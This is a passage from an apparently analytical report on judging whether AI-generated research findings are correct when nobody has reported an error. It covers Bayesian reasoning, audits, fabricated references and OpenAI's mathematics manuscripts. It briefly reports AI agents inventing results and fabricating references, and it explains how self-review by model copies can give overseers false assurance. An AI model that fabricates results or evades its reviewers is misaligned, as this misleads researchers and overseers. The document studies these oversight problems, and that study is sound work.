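Nobody can withdraw a finding until someone reports that it is wrong, and most findings never receive such a report. The fifth premise is that a finding is probably correct if it has stood for a while and nobody has found an error. People often reason this way. A chemist who uses a reaction from a ten-year-old paper rarely tests it separately first, partly because they assume someone would have complained if it didn't work. This reasoning is only as reliable as the assumption that someone would have reported an error.

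### What Bayes' rule gives

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Here the evidence is that nobody has reported an error. Let p be the probability that a finding is correct before taking this into account, and let q be the discovery chance for a wrong finding, as before. Assume for the moment that nobody ever reports an error in a correct finding. Correct findings then always stay silent, while wrong ones stay silent with probability 1 − q. The probability that a silent finding is correct is therefore

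p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose a system releases 2,000 findings and half are correct, so p is 0.5. If exposure is 0.15, the detection chance is 0.4, and people have found half of the errors they will ever find, then q is 0.03. People have therefore refuted 30 of the 1,000 wrong findings. That leaves 970 wrong findings and 1,000 correct ones unrefuted, so silence raises the probability that a finding is correct from 0.5 to 1,000/1,970, or about 0.508.

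The result is very different for the main functions of a popular software library, if a mistake in one would crash most programs that call it. Exposure might be 0.95 and the detection chance 0.9. After enough time, people will have found nearly all the errors they can, so q would be 0.855. Only 145 of 1,000 wrong functions would remain undetected, and silence would raise the probability that a function is correct from 0.5 to 0.873.

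The table shows the effect of silence on findings that start with different probabilities of being correct.

| Discovery chance q | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20.5% | 50.8% | 90.3% |
| 0.18 | 23% | 55% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| 0.855 | 63% | 87% | 98% |

For ordinary findings, the earlier estimates of exposure and detection support a q of at most 0.18, even with unlimited time. A finding that starts with a 50% chance of being correct would therefore reach only 55% if nobody ever found anything wrong with it. Silence multiplies the odds of correctness by 1/(1 − q), so doubling the odds requires a q of 0.5, and multiplying them by ten requires a q of 0.9.

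These figures slightly overstate the evidence from silence, because critics sometimes reject correct findings too. If they reject 5% of correct findings and 18% of wrong ones, silence multiplies the odds that a finding is correct by 0.95/0.82, or 1.16, instead of 1.22.

### Why q needs its own evidence

An overseer can't estimate q, the chance that an error has been reported, from silence alone, because a good system and a neglected one can both draw no error reports. Suppose 100 findings from one system have drawn none. The system may be careful and closely watched, with 2% of its findings wrong and a q of 0.5, or careless and ignored, with 40% wrong and a q of 0.01. The chance of complete silence is about 37% in the first case and 67% in the second. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely beforehand should now think the second more likely.

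A random audit can distinguish the two. If reviewers thoroughly check 200 randomly chosen findings, find 40 wrong ones, and learn that users had already reported two of those, q is about 0.05. With so few errors the estimate is rough, and the true value could be from under 0.01 to about 0.17, but that range still rules out the closely watched system.

### Absence of evidence and severe tests

If an error report would lower the probability that a finding is correct, then the lack of a report has to raise it, though the rise can be too small to matter. This follows from a short proof on Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning. The probability of a hypothesis before an observation is a weighted average of its probability if the observation occurs and its probability if it doesn't, so if one of these is below the average, the other must be above it. The popular saying that absence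 of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false if taken literally.

The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the saying in 2009, with fossils as his central example. If two species share an ancestor and evolved in small steps, intermediate creatures must once have lived. A search that finds no fossils of them is some evidence against a shared ancestor, but it is usually weak because few animals leave fossils and people have searched only a little of the rock. Sober compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis. Suppose biologists had a 1% chance of finding such a fossil if the creatures existed, and no chance if they didn't. Finding nothing is then 99% probable in the first case and certain in the second, so it barely favours the second.

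Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this purely probabilistic view doesn't fit the practice of scientists who study the distant past. They often treat missing evidence as significant even when they had little hope of finding any. Brewer thinks this is justified because the gap gives them a place to start investigating other assumptions behind the hypothesis. An overseer could use silence the same way, by asking whether anyone had the data or a reason to look for errors. That is a sensible way to plan further checks, but it gives no extra reason to believe the finding.

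Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sets a stricter standard. In *Severe Testing* (2025), she writes that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and it has passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. She calls the probability of such a failure the severity of the test. In an earlier work, also titled *Severe Testing* (2019), she wrote that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if people keep it after doing little or nothing that could have refuted it.

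For a finding that has merely gone unrefuted, the severity is roughly q, which measures how well people have probed the finding, not how likely it is to be correct. If p is 0.99 and q is 0.03, an unrefuted finding is almost certainly correct, even though nobody has seriously tested it. If p is 0.01 and q is 0.855, the finding has survived a demanding test but still has only a 6.5% chance of being correct. An overseer deciding whether to act on a finding needs the probability that it is correct. But when a developer claims that its system is reliable, p is what's in dispute, and a high p can hide that silence added almost no evidence unless q is reported separately.

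A cancer research scandal at Duke University shows how a test can lack severity. Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins developed a model that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would help a patient, and more than 100 people signed up for trials based on it. Researchers normally check such a model on data they did not use to build it. A student later revealed that the team had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best, so the model could hardly have failed the check. When outside statisticians kept the data used to build the model separate from the data used to test it, its predictions were no better than chance.

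Mayo also warns against comparing a hypothesis with only one rival, using an example from researchers she disagrees with. Seeing one white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, so it favours the claim that 90% of swans are white over that rival. But it does almost nothing to show that the figure is 90% rather than 30%.

Silence has the same weakness, because it is evidence only against errors that people would have noticed. Suppose half of a system's findings are correct, a quarter contain obvious errors with a q of 0.9, and a quarter contain subtle errors with a q of 0.02. A finding in which no one has reported an error then has a 65% chance of being correct, and if it is wrong, there is a 91% chance that the error is subtle. Even if people found every obvious error, the chance that such a finding is correct would rise only to 67%, so further silence of the same kind would add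 very little. Training may also push AI systems towards subtle errors.

### When n checks find nothing

Doctors face a similar problem when a treatment has caused no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of the rule of three. If none of n patients had a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its risk is about 3/n, as long as n is above 30.

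If a share r of all findings is wrong and reviewers thoroughly check n findings chosen at random, the chance that they find no errors is (1 − r)^n. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, which gives the rule. After 300 checks with no errors, the upper limit on r is 1%, because if more than 1% of the findings were wrong, reviewers would find no errors in 300 checks less than 5% of the time.

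If each check catches only a share q of errors, the limit rises to 3/(n × q). Suppose a system has released 300 findings and nobody has reported an error. If q is 0.03, as many as a third of the findings could be wrong. If q is 0.01, the formula gives 100%, so the silence puts no useful limit on the error rate.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical evidence, recommends asking two questions about any claim that a treatment caused no harm: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers study and for how long? Both questions also apply to research findings.

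Drug regulators are wary of drawing conclusions from silence when reporting is voluntary. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that, under official guidance, companies should not use voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. For an effect that never appeared in trials, they should instead apply the rule of three to the number of patients in those trials. This can overestimate how common a very rare effect is, but a company at least knows how many patients its researchers observed. Users of AI-generated findings are more like the voluntary reporters, since nobody knows how many of them checked for errors.

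Who stayed silent also matters. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people report no burglaries with one where only 10% do, and argues that the first gives stronger grounds for thinking burglary is rare. In a large city, though, even 10% is a big sample, so the main danger is that the people who answered differ from those who didn't, just as prominent findings differ from obscure ones.

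Applying the rule of three can remove most of a study's apparent results. Cancer researchers sometimes look for pieces of RNA that appear in tumours but not in healthy tissue. If a piece appears in only 2% of patients, its absence from 50 healthy samples means little, because under the rule it could still be present in up to 6% of healthy people. When *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel* applied this reasoning to a screen for liver cancer, the number of candidates with adequate support for their absence from healthy tissue fell from 981 to 8.

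### Why failure-free running proves so little

Long before AI systems wrote papers, safety engineers found that an absence of observed failures is limited evidence of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program must run without failing before anyone can call it extremely reliable. One of their examples is an airliner standard that allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This standard is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

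Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the observer started with no view about its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability of it running for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After running for 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, without failing.

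An observer can start with more confidence, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that confidence rather than on the test. In one simple version of the formula, prior belief counts as extra hours of failure-free running. After 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, an observer who wants even odds of a million more would need prior belief worth 999,000 hours. As Littlewood and Strigini put it, such an observer essentially has to believe the conclusion before the test begins.

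Finding and fixing errors along the way doesn't remove the problem. In one set of test data, engineers needed nearly 12 times as much total testing to raise a program's average time between failures less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. Here too, engineers find the easy errors first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

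A good development method gives limited assurance too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no view of how reliable it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Even this is optimistic for research, because the formula requires ten known successes, and ten findings with no reported errors may include several wrong ones.

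The same arithmetic limits what a developer can claim about an AI research system. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 30,000 thorough checks without an error to support a claim that fewer than one finding in 10,000 is wrong. If the developer relies on silence with a q of 0.1, it needs 300,000 findings that nobody has refuted. To support a claim that fewer than 5% of findings are wrong, it needs only about 60 thorough checks without an error.

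### What conservative Bayesian methods add

A strong prior belief could fill the gap if good evidence supported it, so later researchers asked how little an assessor must believe beforehand for failure-free operation to be useful evidence. Their approach, conservative Bayesian inference, began with *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

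An ordinary Bayesian assessor assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but a conservative assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a program fails on at most one request in 1,000. Many sets of probabilities fit this statement. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe how the assessor updates all of them on the test results and reports the least favourable answer.

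If the assessor believes only that there is a 90% chance the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000, clean tests never help. The assessor has to allow for a 90% chance that the rate is exactly one in 1,000 and a 10% chance that it is a tiny bit higher. Clean tests are almost equally likely in both cases, so the assessor's confidence stays at 90% however many tests come back clean.

The answer improves if the assessor can also justify a 30% chance that the program has no faults. A faultless program passes every test, while one that fails once in 1,000 requests has only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. After 3,000 clean tests, the least favourable confidence rises to more than 98%.

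This reasoning fits a single finding quite well, because a finding can simply be correct, but it fits a whole research system badly. A system that releases thousands of findings will almost certainly release some wrong ones, so a 30% chance that it never errs is not credible.

Salako and Muhammad stress that the least favourable beliefs depend on the claim being assessed. An assessment that is conservative about a program's long-run failure rate may therefore not be conservative about its next 100 requests.

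Both examples assume that the tests are independent, meaning that for a given failure rate, passing one test doesn't make passing the next more likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows what happens without this assumption. Suppose a program fails on 1% of requests. If its results are independent, it has less than a 1% chance of passing 500 tests in a row. But if every result repeats the previous one, it has a 99% chance, and 500 successes are no stronger evidence of reliability than one.

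Even a modest suspicion that test results are correlated limits how much confidence testing can provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that all the test inputs may have been easy. Suppose an assessor gives a program a 60% chance of being faultless and a 10% chance that its test results are positively correlated. Under the paper's formula, tests that find no failures can raise the assessor's confidence that the program is faultless to at most about 86%. To go higher, the assessor would need separate evidence that the tests were hard enough.

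### Four findings that nobody has refuted

Heavy use doesn't guarantee that an error will be found, as the FFmpeg flaw showed. This is true even of a theorem that thousands of mathematicians have used, where inferring correctness from silence seems most natural. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. People who only needed values of n below 40 could keep using the formula without a problem. An error in a theorem can go unnoticed in the same way if its users all apply it to ordinary cases and the exception lies elsewhere.

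Successful use also supports the theorem more than its proof, since a true theorem can have a faulty proof.

Silence about an uncited paper may only mean that nobody looked for errors. With exposure near zero, q stays near zero, and ten years of silence are no better evidence than one day. Neglect can even count against a paper. Suppose specialists recognise some bad papers at a glance and ignore them, so that 60% of wrong papers go uncited but only 40% of correct ones do. An uncited paper that started with a 50% chance of being correct then drops to 40%. This doesn't contradict the proof that a lack of error reports must raise the probability, because the overseer has also learned that nobody cited the paper.

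A famous paper's many readers may not have what they need to test it. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper on public debt drew wide attention for almost three years while the spreadsheet with the error stayed private. Readers could criticise the argument, so the lack of a successful objection was some evidence that the text contained no obvious mistake, but it was no evidence about which rows the spreadsheet averaged. Counting readers overstates the paper's exposure to scrutiny, because most of them had no way to see the error. An overseer should ask what the critics could examine before asking how many there were.

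The assumption of independence fails when a finding has been checked only by copies of the AI model that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote separate versions of the same program, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. The versions were more reliable together than alone, but much less reliable than they would have been if they had failed independently. Teams made similar mistakes, and some inputs were hard for everyone. Copies of one AI model have even more in common than the teams did, because they have the same training.

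Copies may still catch careless slips. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, the main agent noticed that its helpers had invented results. Copies are much less useful against errors that the model cannot recognise. The overlap between different models' blind spots has to be measured, but exact copies with the same blind spots are easy to analyse.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 correct findings and 1,000 wrong ones, and can recognise 80% of its own errors. It checks its drafts, discards the 800 wrong findings it recognises and releases the other 1,200, of which 200, or one in six, are wrong. Three copies of the model then review the released findings and report no errors, because the model has already removed every error they could recognise. An overseer who treats these as three independent reviews, each able to catch 80% of the remaining errors, will conclude that fewer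 than two in 1,000 of the findings are wrong. Adding more copies would make the overseer more confident but would not find any of the 200 errors.

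## What happens when output outgrows checking

The evidence on exposure so far comes from human science, where the people who write papers also read, use and review them, so more authors usually means more readers. AI research systems can produce many more findings without adding anyone who could check them.

### A fixed number of checks

Suppose the researchers in a field can thoroughly check C findings a month, and AI systems release N. If nobody can tell in advance which findings are wrong, checking catches on average at most C/N of the errors. If the researchers can check 100 findings a month, they can cover half of 200 but only 5% of 2,000. They will cover less if several of them check the same finding.

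Some errors will also surface through use. If use exposes 5% of wrong findings, independently of any checks, the total share of wrong findings exposed is e = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − C/N). This share falls from 52.5% to just under 10% when output (N) rises from 200 to 2,000.

An overseer who counts error reports won't notice that output has outgrown checking. Suppose 20% of findings are wrong and a thorough check always reveals the error. If 200 findings are released each month, 40 are wrong, and 100 checks will find about 20 of them. If 2,000 are released, 400 are wrong, but 100 checks will still find about 20. The number of reports stays the same while the number of undetected errors rises from about 20 to about 380. Reported errors as a share of findings released would fall from 10% to 1%, which would look like an improvement.

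The unchecked findings also pile up. With 2,000 new findings and 100 checks a month, the backlog reaches 22,800 after a year. Researchers who worked through it in order of release at the same rate would reach the newest finding 19 years later. Human science already has a backlog of this kind. GIJN's *Telltale Data Signs of Bogus Scientific Papers and Fraudulent Academic Research* reports that about 55,000 papers have been retracted so far, while people who screen the literature for fraud think several hundred thousand fakes may be in circulation.

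In practice, researchers would check the most prominent findings first, and the error rate among those is a poor guide to the rest. They might never check the rest, because new prominent findings would use up the 100 checks each month.

Overload can also make each check worse. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) model reviewers who choose between careful assessment and a quick judgement based on surface signs of quality. A quick judgement's advantage to the reviewer is γ + κx, where x is the share of authors who write papers mainly to get them accepted. The constant κ measures how much more time quick review saves as x rises, and γ is negative if careful review is the better choice when x is zero. If γ is −0.3 and κ is 0.5, for example, quick judgement becomes the better choice once x passes 60%. Quick judgement then rewards more such papers, and the field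 can get stuck in this pattern.

Nobody has measured γ or κ, so the model shows only that this could happen. If it does, the detection chance d falls along with exposure. The workload is large. Liu and colleagues note that ICLR, a machine-learning conference, collected 76,139 reviews of 19,525 submissions in 2026.

### References to papers that don't exist

Fabricated references, like those in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, are the best-measured case of errors appearing faster than people catch them. They are among the easiest errors in a paper to check, since anyone can search for the title.

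Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues looked for fabricated references in about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) explains that their software compared each reference with the official record for its identifying number. It then searched four databases for the suspicious references and classed a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases.

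The medical journal *The Lancet* published the results in May 2026. The software classed 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, across 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and for papers from January and February 2026 it was one in 277. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the team could not rule out other causes, such as companies that sell fake papers.

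Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that the papers with fake references included 28 clinical trials and 79 systematic reviews. Systematic reviews combine the results of many studies, and medical guidelines often rely on them. Publishers had corrected or retracted only 1.6% of the affected papers, and none of those actions concerned the fake references.

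The team counted these corrections before publishing the audit, so the count roughly reflects what ordinary reading had achieved. A fake reference takes a minute to check, but journals had publicly dealt with none of the 2,810 cases. This slightly understates discovery, because many of the papers were only months old, and a reader may have noticed a fake reference without getting the journal to act. Still, it suggests that q can be close to zero when hardly anyone checks, even if checking is easy.

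Journals do sometimes catch AI errors. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？*, describe a commentary on the ageing brain published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2025. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of identifying numbers into formatted references and did not check the result. Most of the references could not be traced, and the journal retracted the commentary about nine months after publication.

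The true number of fabricated references is probably much higher than 4,046. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Invented references may well be more common in that group, since an invented paper has no identifier of its own. The audit team estimated that 91% of its flags were correct, but Practical Neurology points out that the team did not estimate how many fabricated references it had missed.

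In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched for 111 million references by title rather than by identifier and measured how many matched nothing. Some titles had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the team counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team had searched, they estimated about 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice what the *Lancet* audit found in three years. Across four archives, the estimate for 2025 was about 147,000. The method can't identify which references are fake, and it would also count titles that went unmatched for any other new reason, but both studies found a steep rise from mid-2024.

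Zhao and colleagues also measured how many fabricated references got past existing checks. About 79% passed the moderators of arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. In a sample of biology papers posted on a similar site, 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published journal versions. Reviewers and editors had handled all of those papers, but they are not normally expected to look up every reference.

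In autumn 2026, Topaz's team published a second study, in PNAS, which found the same problem in 500,000 papers across chemistry, physics, materials science, engineering and computing. According to Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. The software flagged 1,135 references in 619 papers, two of which journals had retracted. More than a third of the fabricated references were in 27 papers.

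Finding fabricated references now takes little effort, but it is harder to decide what to do about them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that two former editors of medical journals want every affected paper retracted. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on what the reference supports, and Topaz agrees. In the *Lancet* audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, so Resnik's approach requires someone to read each paper and judge whether its conclusions depend on them. If that took three hours per paper, the 2,810 papers would take more than 8,000 hours.

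A real reference that doesn't support the claim it's cited for is harder to spot than a fake one. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies AI ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that such references are the bigger problem and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians can check some proofs in Lean, so they should be able to handle a large number of new results better than most researchers. OpenAI tested this in October 2026, when it released the solutions to more than 300 open questions mentioned earlier as 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

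About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each group has one main result, about 216 main results lack a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that the results without a Lean proof may contain errors. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification.

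Errors surfaced within a day. A sign error ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on, so OpenAI withdrew all three. It also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credits its internal audit, but according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), outside experts found it. If OpenAI is right, the withdrawals show that a deliberate search can find errors quickly, but they are not evidence that outside readers can keep up with 722 manuscripts.

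At the end of November, Infobae still put the number of withdrawals at three. That may mean that most of the work is sound, or that few people have finished checking it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about those without a Lean proof.

Poor writing slows this checking, so experts can check fewer manuscripts in the same time. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop. 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) reports that another mathematician tried to read the paper on a problem he had long found interesting, but couldn't understand it and said he would have rejected it as a reviewer.

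The famous problems will probably get attention first, because many specialists will want to know whether the answers are right. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists an answer to a 1940s problem about operator algebras and a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in computer science. But some of the other questions are so specific that mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them, and an answer to a question nobody was asking may have no users to find its errors.

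A Lean proof shows that a conclusion follows from the assumptions as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the Lean version states the intended theorem. The proof also can't show that a result is new. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all with Lean proofs. According to Scientific American, experts then spent days reading nearly 250 pages and concluded that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without properly citing them.

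### Reports of errors also need checking

AI systems can produce error reports as quickly as they produce findings, and someone has to confirm those reports too. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude Code, a programming agent, search the Linux kernel for security flaws one file at a time. It found several serious ones, including one that was 23 years old. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) quotes him as saying he had several hundred more crashes that he had not reported because he had not had time to check them and did not want to send the kernel's maintainers "potential slop". Some of these crashes are probably real flaws, which will stay unreported until someone has time to check them.

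If he had sent everything, the maintainers would have had to do the checking. Suppose a maintainer has time to investigate ten reports a month. At first ten arrive, five of them real, and the maintainer confirms all five. Then people start sending AI-written reports, and 100 arrive each month, ten of them real. The maintainer still has time for only ten, and if all 100 look equally convincing, on average one of the ten investigated will be real. The number of real errors reported has doubled, but the number confirmed has fallen from five to about one.

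Even an accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if errors are rare. In the *Lancet* audit, the software classed about one reference in 24,000 as fabricated. A checker that caught every fake but wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 1,000 would have produced about 97,000 false alarms and about 4,000 correct flags. Topaz's team avoided this by running suspicious references through several more filters. Even so, if 91% of the team's flags were right, more than 350 were wrong, and a journal that acted on every flag would have accused some authors unfairly.

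Criticism of a proof is harder to confirm than a missing reference. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, gave one of OpenAI's prominent results to the GPT-5.6 Sol model. The model's response described the result as a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, 24 Канал reports. One AI system had produced the proof and another had rejected it, so a mathematician would still have to check whether the proof was correct.

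### When more output makes errors easier to find

More output doesn't have to mean worse checking. The capacity C depends on how many hours people have for checking, H, and how many hours each check takes, h. If checkers reveal a share d of the errors they examine, the share of all errors that they catch is

d × H / (h × N)

as long as they have no more time than they need to check everything. The table starts with 200 findings, 1,000 hours and ten hours per check, then raises output tenfold in four different ways.

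| Situation | Findings | Hours available | Hours per check | d | Findings checked | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 50% | 40% |
| Only output grows | 2,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 5% | 4% |
| The hours also triple | 2,000 | 3,000 | 10 | 0.8 | 15% | 12% |
| Reviewers skim | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 5% |
| A tool makes checks 20 times faster | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 100% | 80% |

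Skimming brings the share of findings checked back to 50%, but it catches hardly more errors than carefully checking 5%. An overseer therefore needs to know how good the checks are as well as how many there were. With the faster tool, people catch twice the original share of errors despite the extra output.

AI can provide such tools, which is the best reason to expect checking to keep up. Journals could screen every reference before publication, and 李 and 梅 report that the *Science* family of journals already uses automated checks. Checking may also become automated in mathematics. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its proposed Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. If a model can write the Lean proof along with the ordinary one, much of the checking can grow with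 output.

More findings can also attract more users, because a large collection of related results gives researchers more reason to work in the area. AI agents could be some of these users, building on each new result as soon as it appears. Results that depend on one another also create more chances for a contradiction to appear. But the added use raises e only if the number of users able to notice an error grows faster than the number of findings. If findings increase tenfold and users double, each finding has on average a fifth as many users as before.

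So q rises with output if checking hours grow faster than the hours needed to check everything and the checks don't get worse, or if more users depend on each finding. It falls if output grows faster than both checking hours and the number of users. Quick checks can also become less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that more and more nonexistent papers have entries in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a tool that relies on such a database could accept a fake reference as real.

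The first condition is hardest to meet where each check requires a physical experiment. Anthropic's agents picked out 3,500 candidate enzymes in 21 hours. A laboratory that needed a week to test each one would take 67 years to test them all.

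## Looking for errors on purpose

Overseers can choose which released findings to check, and when, instead of waiting for somebody to stumble on a mistake. This is the main response to low exposure and long lags. For example, a laboratory that needs 67 years to test all 3,500 of Anthropic's candidate enzymes could test a random sample of 60 in a little over a year. That would give Anthropic a fair estimate of how many of the 3,500 its agents identified correctly.

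When overseers search for errors deliberately, exposure is at least as high as the share of findings they check thoroughly, and the lag shrinks to the time a check takes. If they check 5% of a system's findings within a month of release and catch 71% of the errors they examine, they will find about 3.6 of every 100 wrong findings in that month. The earlier estimates for chance discovery were between 0.2 and 4 per 100 in a year.

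### What drawing by lot adds

In a random audit, the auditors know each finding's chance of selection. This would have helped in the earlier example, where researchers tested 30 of a system's 100 well-known findings and 10 of its 900 obscure ones. They found three errors in the first group and four in the second, which suggested an error rate of 17.5%, when the true rate was 37%.

Now suppose auditors test the same numbers of findings but choose them at random within each group. Each well-known finding had a 30 in 100 chance of being selected, so each one tested represents 3.3 findings. Each obscure finding had a 10 in 900 chance, so each one tested represents 90. The three errors among the well-known findings then represent 10 errors, and the four among the obscure ones represent 360. The total is the correct 370 in 1,000. Nobody can do this calculation for errors that surface by chance,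 because nobody knows how likely each finding was to be tested.

The estimate would still be rough, because four errors in ten checks fit any error rate from 12% to 74%. Sensible auditors would therefore move some of their effort from the well-known findings to the obscure ones.

The precision of an audit depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on how much the system releases. If 20% of findings are wrong, 100 random checks will usually estimate that rate to within about eight percentage points, whether the system released 2,000 findings or 200,000. In the earlier example, reported errors stayed at about 20 a month as output outgrew checking, so the researchers had no warning. If they had chosen the 100 findings they checked at random, they could have estimated from the 20 errors that 20% of all findings, or about 400 a month, were wrong. A fixed number of checkers can therefore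 keep measuring a system's error rate even when it releases far too many findings for them to correct every error.

A lottery also removes arguments about why particular papers were chosen for checking. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose work supports higher taxes on the rich. The audit listed 147 serious problems (53 major defects and 94 contested choices), none severe enough to overturn a paper's core result. Zucman called it an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before a vote on a California wealth tax. Even if every item on the list is right, the audit can't show whether these two economists make more mistakes than others, because nobody searched their colleagues' papers in the same way.

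### How many mistakes published papers contain

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, came close to a random audit of AI research. They drew 2,500 papers at random from three leading machine learning venues, with an equal number for each year at each venue. They had GPT-5 search the papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and claims that contradict a paper's own tables, then ran the same model again to filter out false alarms.

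The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers. More than half were mathematical. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one flagged mistake that might affect how a reader interprets or uses the results. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, but the dataset holds about 0.3 million. In papers from the NeurIPS conference, the average rose from 3.8 mistakes in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. The average also rose when the team looked only at the first ten pages of each paper.

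The team manually reviewed all 316 flags the checker raised in 60 papers and confirmed that 263 were real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%. They also inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

These figures give a rough corrected estimate of mistakes per paper. If 83.2% of 4.66 flags are real, a paper has 3.9 confirmed mistakes, and if those are 60% of the total, it has about 6.5. But all 60 papers contained a flag that the checker marked as potentially serious, so its precision on ordinary papers may differ. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* also warns against treating the precision in this sample as the prevalence of errors across all 2,500 papers. The people who judged the flags also built the checker.

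Papers can average several mistakes each without most of their findings being wrong. A reference to the wrong equation counts as a mistake but doesn't affect the findings, and the human reviewers considered only 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes substantive. The checker had marked 76 as substantive, including 62 of those 86. To find the share of wrong findings, an overseer would have to decide, for each mistake, whether the paper's conclusion still holds. That takes far longer than confirming the mistake, and the full sample has about 11,650 flags, of which nearly 2,000 would be false alarms at the measured precision.

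### Planting errors to test the auditor

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditor would have noticed an error. Researchers can test this by planting errors and counting how many the auditor catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten open-access psychology papers, then ran the papers through several versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini and two commercial reviewing tools.

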